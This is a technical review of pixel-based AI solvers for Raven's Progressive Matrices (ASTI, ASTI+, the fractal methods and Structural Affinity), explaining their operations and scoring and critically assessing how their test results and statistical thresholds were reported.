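Kunda and colleagues suggested that ASTI could handle figures that change places by comparing panels along diagonals. They suggested that it could handle mixed rules by finding one transformation that accounts for some of the pixels, then looking for another that accounts for the rest.

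The version in Kunda's dissertation added diagonals, including ones that wrap around the edges of the matrix, but still couldn't divide a panel into parts. In the matrix above, the diagonal from the top left passes through two circles and ends at the gap. The first circle, left unchanged, matches the second perfectly, so the method correctly predicts a third.

This version solved eight problems in Set D, which suggests that figures changing places had caused more of the failures than mixed rules had. But the diagonals may not account for the whole gain, because Kunda also changed how the program cut up the pages and how dark a pixel had to be to count as black. Yang, McGreggor and Kunda (2022) later scored 57 out of 60 with an extended version, described in *Visual-Imagery-Based Analogical Construction in Geometric Matrix Reasoning Task*.

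### Results on the Advanced test

In *Reasoning on the Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices Test with Iconic Visual Representations*, Kunda, McGreggor and Goel (2012) reported that the affine method solved 21 of the 48 APM problems, seven in Set I and 14 in Set II. Random guessing would solve six on average.

The 21 is a combined total. The researchers ran the method on the original grey scans and on pure black and white versions, with both similarity measures, and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right. Someone taking the test can't submit several answers and keep the correct one. The best single run used black and white pictures with Jaccard similarity and solved 18 problems, six in Set I and 12 in Set II. The version in Kunda's dissertation also solved 18.

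Carpenter and colleagues left 14 APM problems out of their tests. The affine method solved eight of those 14, but only 13 of the 34 that their programs attempted. At least three of the omitted problems were continuous patterns like those in Set A of the SPM, which suit a pixel method and are hard to describe in symbols.

### What Kunda and colleagues claim

Kunda and colleagues conclude that a solver can answer a sizeable share of Raven's problems directly from pixels, without first turning the pictures into symbols. The scores support this, since even the weakest version solved 33 SPM problems, far more than guessing would. Their conclusion doesn't imply that pixels work better than symbols, and they say they did not set out to show that.

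The 2020 paper *Symmetry as an Organizing Principle for Geometric Intelligence* describes ASTI's performance as comparable to that of earlier methods, even though ASTI has no prior knowledge of geometric objects. This overstates the performance of the 2013 versions, which solved between 11 and 15 of the 36 problems in Sets C to E, while Cirillo and Ström's program had solved 28.

ASTI also depends on choices people made in advance. Kunda took the SPM before developing ASTI and used the test to decide what abilities the program might need. Rotations and overlays are much more general than a list of Raven's rules, but the assumption that parallel rows share an operation is specific to puzzles like these.

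Kunda had not taken the CPM or APM before running ASTI on them, so the results give some idea of how well those choices carry over to new problems. The dissertation version solved 35 of the 36 problems on the easy CPM, including all 12 in Set Ab, which does not appear in the SPM. It solved fewer than half of the problems on the much harder APM.

Kunda and colleagues call ASTI a "content model" rather than a step-by-step model of how people solve the test. They use it to test whether pictures contain enough information to solve the problems using operations that people could plausibly perform in their heads. There is some evidence that people can perform these operations. In experiments on mental rotation, people take longer to compare two objects when the angle between them is larger, and other studies have found that people can add parts to an imagined picture or remove them.

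For each of its eight base transformations, ASTI tries every shift that leaves some overlap between the two panels, or about 48,000 shifts for panels of 135 by 90 pixels. Because the search is exhaustive, Kunda does not treat reaction times or eye movements as valid measures for the model.

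## The extended affine method and the choice of comparisons

ASTI's successor, ASTI+, solved 57 of the 60 SPM problems, up from 50 for the version in Kunda's dissertation. It first appeared in *Not Quite Any Way You Slice It* (Yang, McGreggor and Kunda, 2020), and Yang and colleagues described it more fully in 2022. They were mainly interested in how a solver decides which panels to compare. Someone taking the test might compare the top row with the bottom one and ignore the middle, or use the middle row to check an idea from the top.

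ASTI+ searches at three levels. At the lowest level, it looks for an operation that produces one panel from others. At the middle level, it looks for an analogy, which pairs a complete set of panels with an incomplete set that should share the operation. At the top level, a strategy determines how the solver weighs the results and picks a candidate. The input is again scanned panels in pure black and white.

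### More operations on pictures

ASTI+ has 20 operations. Nine are affine: ASTI's eight rotations and reflections, and a new one that doubles the area of a picture. The other eleven treat pictures as sets of black pixels:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Add, subtract or XOR a difference (three operations) | Finds what changes from A to B and makes the same change to C |
| Duplicate | Finds how copies of A make up B and lays out copies of C in the same way |
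| Rearrange | Splits the panels into connected parts and moves the parts of C as those of A moved |
| Unite, intersect, XOR (three operations) | Combines two panels into a third |
| Inverse unite | Recovers the third panel when the first is a combination of the other two |
| Shadow mask unite | Fills in two figures, finds where the filled shapes overlap, and keeps the original black pixels there |
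| Preserving subtract | Subtracts a difference between the second and third panels, provided that both contain the first |

As well as Jaccard similarity, ASTI+ uses a one-sided version:

J_A(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

This is Tversky's formula with α = 1 and β = 0. It equals 1 whenever A lies entirely inside B, so it suits operations that add something to a picture.

### Analogies and the expanded grid

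The simplest analogy in a 2×2 matrix is A:B::C:?, or "A is to B as C is to the missing panel". In a 3×3 matrix with panels A to H, a row analogy such as A:B:C::G:H:? ignores the middle row. ASTI+ therefore also uses recursive analogies, or analogies between analogies, which split the matrix into two subproblems. The first compares the top and middle rows, treating F as missing and as the only candidate answer. The second compares the middle and bottom rows, where the last panel is actually missing. The right operation should solve both equally well.

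ASTI+ also compares panels from different rows and columns. To find these comparisons, it expands the matrix by repeating it, so that panels next to each other in the original stay next to each other:

```
A B C A B C
D E F D E F
G H ? G H ?
```

It then outlines four-sided regions that contain each panel once and have the gap at a corner. One slanted region contains B, C and A from the top line, F, D and E from the next, and G, H and the gap from the last. Reading down the slant gives a new matrix:

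```
B F G
C D H
A E ?
```

In the earlier puzzle of a circle, a square and a triangle that change places, the new rows are three squares, three triangles, and two circles followed by the gap. The version in Kunda's dissertation could already follow such diagonals, but the expanded grid gives a systematic way to list them and other comparisons. Yang and colleagues do not suggest that people search this way.

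### The MAT, O and MATO scores

The MAT score measures how well an analogy and an operation explain the given panels. The O score measures how well they explain a candidate placed in the gap. MATO is the weighted average of the two. For the analogy A:B::C:? and a left-to-right flip, the scores are:

MAT = J(flip(A), B)

O = J(flip(C), candidate)

MATO = (MAT + O) / 2

An invented 2×2 puzzle shows how they work together. Here are the matrix and two of its candidates:

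```
A      B
##.    .##
#..    ..#
###    ###

C      ?
###
#..
#..

1      2
###    ###
.##    #..
..#    #..
```

B is the mirror image of A, so the answer should be the mirror image of C. Candidate 1 is that figure with an extra black pixel in the centre, such as a smudge might leave on a scan. Candidate 2 is a copy of C. The table compares two operations, flipping a panel and leaving it unchanged:

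| Operation | MAT | Candidate | O | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 1.0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Flip | 1.0 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Flipping A produces B exactly, so the flip has a MAT score of 1. A and B share only four of the eight pixels found in either, so leaving A unchanged scores 0.5. Flipping C produces five of candidate 1's six pixels, for an O score of 0.83. Candidate 1, the correct answer, has the highest MATO score, but candidate 2 has the highest O score because it is a copy of C and matches the unchanged C perfectly.

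In a 3×3 matrix, each subproblem of a recursive analogy has its own MAT and O scores. With two subproblems, three of the four scores concern only given panels, since F stands in for the candidate in the first. ASTI+ averages those three to get the overall MAT score, which makes the final score

MATO = (3·MAT + O) / 4

where O is the score for the real candidate.

Operations that add or subtract a difference need separate treatment. ASTI+ takes the difference from B, so adding it to A and comparing the result with B would be a weak test. For the add operation, it instead uses J_A(A, B) as the MAT score, which measures how much of A is inside B. A poor explanation can still score high, since a single dot inside a large black square scores 1. ASTI+ corrects for this only in the O score, which averages three measurements: how much of C is inside the candidate, how similar the added pixels are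 in the two pairs, and how similar the prediction is to the candidate.

### Choosing what to maximise

Once it has these scores, a solver can still choose an answer in several ways. Yang and colleagues defined six strategies:

| Strategy | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| M-confident | Fixes the analogy and operation with the highest MAT score, then finds the candidate that suits them best |
| M-neutral | Finds the operation with the highest MAT score for each analogy, then the analogy and candidate with the highest MATO score |
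| M-prudent | Finds the highest MATO score among all combinations of analogy, operation and candidate |
| O-confident | Gives the same answers as M-confident |
| O-neutral | Follows M-neutral but uses the O score for the final choice |
| O-prudent | Finds the highest O score among all combinations |

The two confident strategies give the same answers because both fix the MAT score before evaluating the candidates. With that score fixed, the candidate with the highest O score also has the highest MATO score.

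In their first experiment, Yang and colleagues gave every strategy the full set of operations and analogies. M-neutral and M-prudent each solved 57 SPM problems, and M-confident solved 55. O-neutral and O-prudent did far worse, especially on the 3×3 problems in Sets C to E. They report that scores ranged from 13 to 57 when only the strategy changed. The weakest strategy therefore scored close to chance, even though it had the same operations and analogies as the strategies that solved 57.

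Matrix size probably explains much of this. The O score leaves out half of the MATO score in a 2×2 matrix and three-quarters of it in a 3×3 matrix with two subproblems. The 3×3 matrix also has more analogies to try, and each is another chance to match a wrong candidate by accident.

M-confident can fail in a different way. It chooses one explanation before evaluating the candidate answers, so it cannot recover if a poor explanation has the highest MAT score. The uncorrected scores for difference operations may make this more likely. But it failed on only two problems this way, so on the SPM the highest-scoring explanation of the given panels was nearly always good enough to find the answer.

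In Yang and colleagues' results, the confident strategy loses nothing when the solver switches from MATO to O, even though it relies completely on finding a good MAT score first. This is the reverse of their claim that performance drops more when a strategy relies more heavily on finding such a score first.

### Why copies of neighbouring panels are a trap

In *Methods for Classifying Errors on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test*, Kunda, Soulières and colleagues (2013) sorted the SPM's distractors, or wrong candidates, by type. They defined a repetition distractor as a copy of the panel to the left of the gap, above it, or diagonally up and to the left. By their count, these make up roughly a quarter of all candidates on the test.

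A solver that uses only the O score cannot rule out such copies. For almost any matrix, it can choose an analogy that leads from a neighbouring panel to the gap, leave that panel unchanged and match the copy almost perfectly. The correct answer often has a lower O score because small errors in drawing and scanning make its match less exact. Only the given panels provide evidence that "leave it unchanged" is the wrong rule, and the O score does not take them into account.

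O-neutral avoids some of these errors because it uses the MAT score to choose an operation for each analogy. But it then ignores how high that score was. If the best operation for a poor analogy leaves the panel unchanged, an answer that copies the panel can still be chosen.

The researchers' scatter plots fit this explanation. When the M strategies answered correctly, the MAT score was usually about as high as the O score or higher. Many of the O strategies' wrong answers had a high O score and a lower MAT score.

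Yang and colleagues suspect that the test's designers deliberately included such distractors, which copy panels from the matrix and would mislead an O-only solver. The evidence is mixed. Yang and Kunda describe a program from Sandia National Laboratories that imitates the SPM, and copying a panel from the matrix is one of its six ways of making a wrong answer. But Kunda and colleagues cite a 1994 study that found no sign of a systematic method behind the SPM's distractors.

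Predicting the answer first does not fully remove the problem. Kunda and colleagues made 96 weakened versions of the 50-point ASTI by removing operations and comparisons, and these scored between 15 and 50. They compared 38 of these versions with 38 typically developing children and 38 autistic children who had similar total scores. The ASTI versions chose repetition distractors more often than either group of children did. Since ASTI builds its prediction from panels next to the gap, a wrong prediction often looks like one of those panels.

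### Which comparisons solve which problems

The second experiment kept the M-prudent strategy and changed the operations and analogies. Yang and colleagues sorted the operations into four groups: affine, difference, matching (duplicate and rearrange) and set operations such as unite and XOR. They also sorted the analogies into four groups by the shape of the region on the expanded grid.

Simple row and column analogies, combined with difference operations, did well on Sets A to C. A group of less obvious analogies, which the researchers call R, did well on Sets D and E when combined with set operations, but poorly on the first three sets. This is partly because R contains analogies only for 3×3 matrices, which don't apply to the 2×2 problems in Sets A and B. R's weak result on Set C is more informative because that set does use 3×3 matrices.

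Adding groups of operations raised the score more than adding groups of analogies, but Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that operations matter more than analogies. The simple analogies beat each of the other groups whichever operations they used, and they could solve most of the same problems in Sets A to C with a different operation. A finer division of the analogies might have shown larger differences.

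The scores of the different configurations covered much of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles for people aged 6 to 19. *AI, Visual Imagery, and a Case Study on the Challenges* (Kunda, 2021) gives average scores for American children of about 26 at age eight, 40 at twelve and 49 at sixteen. According to the 2020 paper, the results suggest that building the right analogies may contribute to differences between people.

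That is possible, but the overlap in scores is weak evidence for it. Removing parts from any strong solver will produce a range of lower scores, whatever those parts do. A better test would check whether people with a given score miss the same problems, and choose the same wrong answers, as a solver without a particular kind of analogy.

The experiments give better evidence about the solver itself. The original ASTI already used a strategy roughly equivalent to M-prudent, so a new strategy can't explain most of the gain from 50 to 57. The gain more likely came from the additional operations and analogies and from a new way of using the candidates.

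### What the 57 depends on

Yang and colleagues wrote the operations by hand, largely after inspecting the Raven's test. According to the 2020 paper, they also fitted some settings to these particular scans, including how dark a pixel had to be to count as black. The result therefore shows that these operations and comparisons can express the answers to 57 SPM problems, but not how well they would handle unfamiliar ones.

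ASTI+ also uses the candidates before it finishes its prediction. To unite two panels, it first positions them by aligning each with the third panel of the row. The last row has no third panel, so ASTI+ uses a candidate instead. The researchers call this "option-informed constructive matching" and place it between methods that predict an answer and then match it to the candidates and methods that try each candidate.

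For inverse unite, the candidate affects the prediction more directly. Suppose a row starts with panel C of the bar example, followed by A and then B, so that the combined figure comes first. Subtracting the second panel from the first leaves only pixel (2,3), but the third panel should also contain (2,2), which both bars share. ASTI+ recovers the shared pixel with the formula

first − (second − third)

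When the third panel is missing, a candidate takes its place in the formula. Any candidate that contains (2,3) and lies inside the first panel, even a copy of that panel, then produces a prediction identical to itself. A match between prediction and candidate is therefore weaker evidence here than in the original ASTI, whose prediction did not depend on the candidates.

The solver also uses the same procedure on every problem, whereas people often change their approach during a test. Yang (2024), in *Visual Abstract Reasoning in Computational Imagery*, later developed a theory called consistency-based analogy making, which treats the search for an analogy as an optimisation problem that a neural network could solve.

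In ASTI+, as in ASTI, a single operation has to account for a whole analogy. Yang and colleagues think one operation is enough for most of the SPM, but they expect APM problems to need several operations and analogies at once, and a way to coordinate them.

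## The fractal method: comparing how pictures are built from each other

ASTI and ASTI+ look for a single operation that accounts for a whole panel, whereas the fractal method cuts the panel into square blocks and finds, for each block, an operation that copies a piece of another panel into it. The list of these operations describes how to build one panel from the other. To solve a puzzle, the program tries each candidate in the gap and compares the lists for the last row and column with the lists for the complete rows and columns.

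*A Fractal Approach Towards Visual Analogy* (McGreggor, Kunda and Goel, 2010) described a first version of the method for 2×2 matrices. In 2014, McGreggor and colleagues published a fuller version, Fractal Ravens, which can also change the size of the blocks. Like ASTI, it works on the pixels of scanned panels, but the researchers did not clean up specks or other flaws in the scans.

### Building one picture from pieces of another

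The method comes from fractal compression, which stores pictures by using the resemblance between their parts. It rests on the collage theorem. Suppose you cover a picture with shrunken copies of parts of itself and record where each piece came from and where it went. If this collage closely matches the picture, a computer can start from any image, apply the recorded instructions repeatedly, and end up with something close to the original. If the collage differs from the picture by a distance ε, and each copy is shrunk to s times its original size, the final image differs from the picture by at most ε/(1 − s), which is 2ε for half-size copies.

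Fractal Ravens mostly builds a panel from a different panel, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that case. Instructions for building panel B from panel A turn A into something like B. If they are applied again to the result, they take pieces from the places where A had the useful pieces, and B may have something else there. McGreggor and colleagues write that the instructions would still produce the target from any starting image, which therefore doesn't follow. The mistake doesn't affect the solver, because it only compares instructions and never uses them to rebuild a picture.

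To encode B in terms of A, the program does the following:

1. It lays a square grid over B.
2. It shrinks A to half its width and height.
3. For each block of B, it tries every fragment of the shrunken A that has the same size, in the same eight orientations that ASTI uses.
4. It adds up the squared differences in grey value between the fragment and the block, and keeps the fragment with the lowest total. If several fragments tie, it keeps the nearest one.
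5. It works out how much lighter or darker to make the fragment, which is three-quarters of the difference in average brightness.

In the worked example in *Fractals and Ravens*, each panel is 134 pixels wide and 84 high. Dividing a panel into 16-pixel blocks gives nine columns and six rows, or 54 blocks. The shrunken source is 67 by 42 pixels, so a 16-pixel fragment fits in 1,404 positions. With eight orientations, the program makes 11,232 comparisons for each block.

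The tie-breaking step matters because much of a Raven's panel is blank. A white block matches every white fragment equally well, so without a fixed rule for choosing among them, the program might record a different source each time.

A drawback of shrinking the source is that a row of identical circles and a row of identical squares get different instructions, even though neither row changes. The fractal method has to build a circle from half-sized pieces of an identical circle, and a square from half-sized pieces of an identical square. ASTI can record that a panel stays the same, whatever it shows.

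### Codes and features

The program stores the instruction for each block as a fractal code with six elements:

| Element | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source position | Where the fragment was in the source panel |
| Destination position | Where the block is in the target panel |
| Orientation | Which of the eight rotations and flips to use |
| Size | The width of the block |
| Colour shift | How much lighter or darker to make the fragment |
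| Colour operation | How to apply the colour shift |

It then makes a feature from every non-empty selection of these six elements, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 features. One feature is the orientation alone, another is the orientation and the colour shift, and another is the complete code. Features without positions can match a change anywhere in the panel, while the complete code matches only an identical one.

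Two codes that match on k elements share 2ᵏ − 1 features. Suppose a block in one row is a flipped copy of a fragment 32 pixels to its left, and in another row the same copying occurs 16 pixels lower. The source and destination positions differ but the other four elements match, so the codes share 15 of their 63 features. If the destinations also matched, the codes would share 31.

In both of these codes, the fragment moves 32 pixels to the right. The 2010 version had a feature that recorded this movement. The 2014 version can't express it with any selection of its six elements, so it misses this part of the resemblance. Every block in a given grid is the same size, so the size element distinguishes nothing within that grid.

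### Comparing rows and columns

Building B from A produces different codes from building A from B, so the program does both and pools the features. In the worked example this gives

54 blocks × 63 features × 2 directions = 6,804 features

for each pair of panels. The example is a puzzle of the form A:B::C:? with six candidates. The program encodes A with B, then C with each candidate, and measures the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of features. The correct candidate scores 0.842. The next best scores 0.624 and the worst 0.517.

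In a 3×3 matrix, the program encodes every pair of panels in a row in both directions, which gives six sets of codes per row. It does the same for each column. In the last row, two of the six sets relate G and H, the two given panels, so they are the same for every candidate answer and make the candidates' scores more alike.

The program pools all the pairs in both directions, so the order of the panels makes no difference. This suits puzzles in which every row has the same figures in a different order, such as the earlier one with a circle, a square and a triangle. The correct candidate completes the same set of three pictures in the last row, so that row's features match those of the other rows, apart from differences due to printing and scanning. McGreggor and colleagues don't discuss this, but it may have helped in Set D, where the 2013 versions of ASTI failed. However, the program can't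 distinguish a row in which the third panel combines the first two from a row in which the first panel combines the other two.

Each candidate in a 3×3 matrix gets four similarity scores, two from comparing the last row with the complete rows and two from comparing the last column with the complete columns. In a 2×2 matrix it gets one for the row and one for the column. The program treats these scores as the coordinates of a point and uses the point's distance from zero as the overall score:

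score = √(s₁² + s₂² + …)

Squaring gives extra weight to high similarities. In a 2×2 matrix, a candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.91, while one with two similarities of 0.6 scores 0.85. A candidate that fits the row well and the column badly can therefore beat one that fits both fairly well, although the right answer should fit both.

For the real tests, the researchers replaced Jaccard similarity with the one-sided measure that ASTI+ also uses, which doesn't penalize a candidate for features that appear only in its row or column. In a small arrow puzzle from the 2010 paper, the relation between the top two panels has 39 features. The winning candidate shares 21 of them and has 24 others, while its closest rival shares 16 and has 11 others. Their Jaccard similarities are 0.33 and 0.32, but the one-sided measure separates them more clearly, at 0.54 and 0.41. However, it would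 also give a high score to a cluttered candidate that happened to contain the right features.

### Changing the size of the blocks

Large blocks miss small details, and very small blocks look much the same everywhere. Fractal Ravens starts with one block as large as the panel. If no single candidate stands out, it halves the block width and starts again.

To decide whether a candidate stands out, it calculates

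D = (S − μ) / (σ / √n)

where S is the candidate's score, μ is the average score of all n candidates, and σ is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how spread out they are. Statisticians call σ/√n the standard error. For what the researchers describe as 95% confidence, D has to be above 1.96. If exactly one candidate passes, the program returns it. If it never finds a grid size with exactly one, it gives no answer.

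McGreggor and colleagues show the results for one 3×3 puzzle at seven grid sizes. Candidate 3 is correct. The table gives its D value and that of its closest rival:

| Block width in pixels | Features in a row | Candidate 3 | Best rival | Candidates above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 378 | 6.39 | 0.50 (candidate 4) | 1 |
| 100 | 1,512 | 3.48 | 4.17 (candidate 2) | 2 |
| 50 | 6,048 | 2.93 | 2.78 (candidate 2) | 4 |
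| 25 | 24,192 | 4.49 | 2.18 (candidate 2) | 2 |
| 12 | 109,242 | 3.96 | 2.34 (candidate 8) | 2 |
| 6 | 436,968 | 4.10 | 1.92 (candidate 8) | 1 |
| 3 | 1,696,842 | 4.01 | 2.82 (candidate 8) | 2 |

The researchers use this puzzle to show that ties can disappear at the right level of detail, as they do at 6 pixels, and return at a finer one. They say candidate 3 has the highest similarity, but at 100 pixels candidate 2 is more similar. The result at 6 pixels is also narrow, since candidate 8 misses the threshold by only 0.04.

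Under the published procedure, the program would have stopped at 200 pixels and never reached 6, because candidate 3, the right answer, is the only one above the threshold at 200. At that size each panel is a single block, so all the positions are the same and the codes can differ only in orientation and colour. The program would have solved the puzzle by comparing little more than the panels' orientation and overall darkness.

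McGreggor and colleagues suggest that 378 features may be too few to rely on, and that the program could learn to recognise grids that are too coarse or too fine. In the example, the average score falls from 0.589 at 200 pixels to 0.310 at 100, then rises to 0.948 at 3 pixels. McGreggor's doctoral dissertation, *Fractal Reasoning* (2013), proposes using such signs to exclude unsuitable grids automatically. It also applies the method to odd-one-out puzzles and other tests.

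### What 95% confidence means here

The standard error measures how precisely a sample estimates an average. It gets smaller as the sample grows, even if the individual values stay just as spread out. The standard deviation is the usual measure for judging whether one value stands apart from the others.

With eight candidates, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √8, or about 2.83. A candidate therefore passes if its score is

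1.96 / 2.83 ≈ 0.69

standard deviations above the average. With six candidates the figure is 0.80. Plenty of ordinary values in any set of scores are that far above the average.

If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and contained no information about the answer, about a quarter of the candidates would still pass. That is an average of two out of eight, or 1.3 out of six. The 95% label therefore doesn't mean that such a score would arise by chance only 5% of the time, or that 95% of the answers that pass are correct.

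The low threshold also creates ties. When two candidates pass, the program treats the puzzle as ambiguous, even if one scores far higher. At 25 pixels, for example, it treats candidates 3 and 2 as tied, although their D values are 4.49 and 2.18.

A standard test for a single outlier is much stricter. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, works through an example with eight values. The largest must be at least 2.032 standard deviations above the average to count as an outlier at the 5% level, which corresponds to a D value of 5.75. In the 3×3 puzzle, candidate 3 reaches that threshold only at 200 pixels. At 6 pixels, its score is 1.45 standard deviations above the average.

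In the worked example with six candidates, the score of 0.842 is 1.94 standard deviations above the average, which does exceed the cut-off of 1.82 that the same formula gives for six values. The method can therefore make one candidate stand out by ordinary statistical standards, but passing the 95% threshold isn't enough to show that a candidate meets those standards.

The choice of yardstick doesn't change which candidate has the highest score, so a program that picked the highest-scoring candidate at a fixed grid size would avoid the problem.

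### Detected and determined answers

McGreggor and colleagues ran Fractal Ravens on all four printed tests and reported two totals for each:

| Test | Problems | Detected | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 60 | 50 | 38 |
| APM | 48 | 42 | 28 |
| CPM | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| SPM Plus | 60 | 50 | 39 |

An answer counts as detected if the correct candidate passed the 95% threshold, even if other candidates did too. It counts as determined if at least one of several tie-breaking strategies could identify it. Of the 12 SPM problems whose answers were detected but not determined, nine were ties between two or three candidates.

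The detected total allows ties, so it isn't a test score in the usual sense, but the researchers compare it with human norms. By their comparison, 50 on the SPM is average for people over 16, and 42 on the APM is above the 75th percentile for adults of every age. The determined total of 38 on the SPM would be slightly below the average for American twelve-year-olds.

The detected total is also hard to interpret because the researchers tried five or six grid sizes for each problem but do not explain how they combined the results. If passing at any one grid size was enough, each candidate had several chances to pass. With random scores, eight candidates and five independent grid sizes, the correct candidate would pass at least once about 76% of the time. Scores at different grid sizes are related, so the true figure would be lower, but without an estimate of it we cannot tell how much of the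 total is due to chance.

The determined total is hard to interpret because McGreggor and colleagues never describe their tie-breaking strategies in the paper, though they promise to do so after the results. Because success with any strategy was enough, the total of 38 may also be higher than any one strategy would have scored. For example, if two candidates tie and each of two strategies flips its own coin, at least one will pick the right candidate 75% of the time, though either alone would be right only half the time.

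An earlier version of the fractal method shows how large this effect can be. Kunda and colleagues tested it on the APM in 2012 and pooled its runs, as they did with the affine method. Here the runs varied in which of the two kinds of scan they used and in whether they compared rows, columns or both. The best single combination solved 24 of the 48 problems (seven in Set I and 17 in Set II), and the pooled runs solved 38.

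The CPM repeats the Set B problems from the SPM in colour, which provides an accidental check on how stable the results are. Fractal Ravens detected ten of the Set B answers in the SPM but only seven in the CPM, and it determined eight in the SPM and five in the CPM. The differences must come from the printing, the scans or the way the researchers cut up the pages.

The clearest result for the whole SPM comes from the version of the program in *Fractal Analogies* (McGreggor, Kunda and Goel, 2011). It compared eight relationships in each 2×2 matrix, including diagonals, and 48 in each 3×3 matrix. It then chose the candidate with the highest overall score, so it gave one answer to every problem. It solved 32 of the 60 problems, about average for children aged nine to ten. This is far above guessing, so the features contain useful information about the answers.

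### Higher and lower thresholds

McGreggor and Goel (2014), in *Confident Reasoning on Raven's Progressive Matrices Tests*, tested a closely related program, Confident Ravens. They reduced the block width by 10 pixels at a time instead of halving it, which gave 14 to 22 grid sizes per problem. They also ran the program at every grid size instead of stopping at the first one that gave a single answer.

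At the 95% threshold, it detected 54 answers on the SPM (22 of them ambiguous), 43 on the APM (27 ambiguous), 35 on the CPM (5 ambiguous) and 58 on the SPM Plus (23 ambiguous). It detected more answers than Fractal Ravens on all four tests, but the extra grid sizes also gave the correct candidate more chances to pass.

McGreggor and Goel then varied the threshold. The table shows their SPM results, with the number of candidates that would pass on average if eight scores were random:

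| Label | Standard deviations above average | Random scores that pass, out of 8 | Detected | Detected without a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 3.1 | 58 | 16 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 2.7 | 57 | 21 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 2.3 | 55 | 26 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 2.0 | 54 | 32 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 1.5 | 53 | 39 |
| 99.9% | 1.16 | 1.0 | 49 | 45 |
| 99.99% | 1.38 | 0.6 | 41 | 40 |

McGreggor and Goel suggest that 95% may be a reasonable threshold, because the scores and the number of ties change at a markedly different rate between 95% and 99.9%, but their figures support a stricter one. Moving from 95% to 99.9% loses five detected answers on the SPM but removes 18 ties, so the number of correct answers without a tie rises from 32 to 45. That number also rises from 16 to 30 on the APM and from 35 to 48 on the SPM Plus. On the CPM it is 30 at both thresholds and peaks at 32 at 99%.

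This is roughly what we would expect from how the threshold is calculated. At 99.9%, an average of one in eight random scores passes, so the threshold comes closer to picking a single candidate. Even the 99.99% threshold is well below the standard outlier test's cut-off of 2.032 standard deviations.

At 95%, nearly all the ambiguous answers were ties between two candidates. McGreggor and Goel see this narrowing as useful because a second method would have only two candidates to examine. The pair would be a good starting point if it reliably included the correct candidate, but random scores would also leave two out of eight on average.

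McGreggor and Goel are more cautious about their totals than the Fractal Ravens paper, which claims to match or exceed every published solver. They note that other solvers had to choose one answer per problem, and call their own totals a "potential high score" if the program could resolve its ties. Even the untied answers don't quite amount to a score, because a program that stops at the first grid size with a single candidate returns that candidate whether or not it is correct. Neither paper reports how often the single candidate was wrong.

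## The Structural Affinity method: inferring the generation rule from pixel counts

*The Structural Affinity Method for Solving the Raven's Progressive Matrices Test for Intelligence* (Shegheva and Goel, 2018) describes a solver that infers which of Carpenter's rules fit the matrix, then uses those rules to rank the candidates. ASTI and the fractal method, by contrast, compare pictures without naming the rule behind a puzzle. The Structural Affinity method solved 44 of the 48 SPM problems in Sets B to E.

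The solver counts how often each combination of black and white pixels occurs at the same position in two or three panels, and bases its later calculations on those counts. It doesn't identify shapes and, unlike ASTI, doesn't rotate, flip or shift the panels.

### Panels as a network

A Markov random field, or Markov network, is a way of drawing which uncertain quantities depend on each other. Each quantity is a node, and lines called edges join the nodes that depend on each other directly. If you know the values of a node's neighbours, the rest of the network adds no further information about that node. Each edge or connected group has a factor, a table that gives a number to every combination of values. Multiplying the factors gives the probability of a complete set of values x:

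P(x) = φ₁(x) · φ₂(x) · … / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computer vision programs use such networks to recognise objects and divide pictures into regions.

In the Structural Affinity method, the nodes are panels and candidate answers, and the factors, called affinity factors, are tables of pixel counts. Shegheva and Goel use the network mainly to record which panels are related and how strongly. They never multiply the factors to find the probability of a whole matrix.

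For two panels, A and B, an affinity factor has four entries. In one example, 1,000 pixels are black in both panels, 200 are black only in A, 500 are black only in B, and 2,000 are white in both. The Jaccard similarity of A and B is 1,000 / 1,700, or 0.59, which combines the 200 and the 500 in its denominator. The affinity factor keeps them separate, so it shows whether a figure mostly gained or mostly lost pixels from A to B.

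Three panels give eight combinations. The table below gives the counts for the bar example, with b for black and w for white. The letters follow the order of the panels, so bwb means black in the first and third panels and white in the second. The last four columns show G and H with each candidate in the gap.

| Combination | A, B, C | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
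| bbb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bbw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bwb | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| bww | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| wbb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| wbw | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wwb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| www | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Candidate 1, the correct answer, has exactly the same counts as the complete row, even though the bars are in different places. Candidate 2 leaves out a pixel that is black only in H, which moves one pixel from wbb to wbw. Candidate 3 leaves out the pixel that G and H share, which moves one from bbb to bbw. Candidate 4 has three black pixels where G and H are both white, and it is white everywhere that G is black.

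These eight counts are enough to check all five of ASTI's overlays, as long as the panels need no shifting. The union of the first two panels equals the third exactly when bbw, bww, wbw and wwb are all zero, as they are in the complete row. XOR fails for that row because it has one bbb pixel. Shegheva and Goel use the counts to identify a rule before choosing an answer, although a solver could skip that step and choose the candidate whose table is closest to that of the complete row.

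### Finding the strong links

A 3×3 matrix has 36 possible pairs of panels, and most are of little use. The method starts with a candidate linked to all the other panels, estimates how strongly the candidate depends on each, and drops the weak links. It gives priority to the smallest group of panels that could form one unit of the pattern, and then to the group with the least change. A group can be a row, a column, a diagonal or a triangle. Shegheva and Goel hypothesize that the correct candidate will produce the highest-scoring network.

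To measure the links, the method uses independence tests such as the chi-squared test. This test compares the observed counts with those we would expect if the colours in the two panels were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

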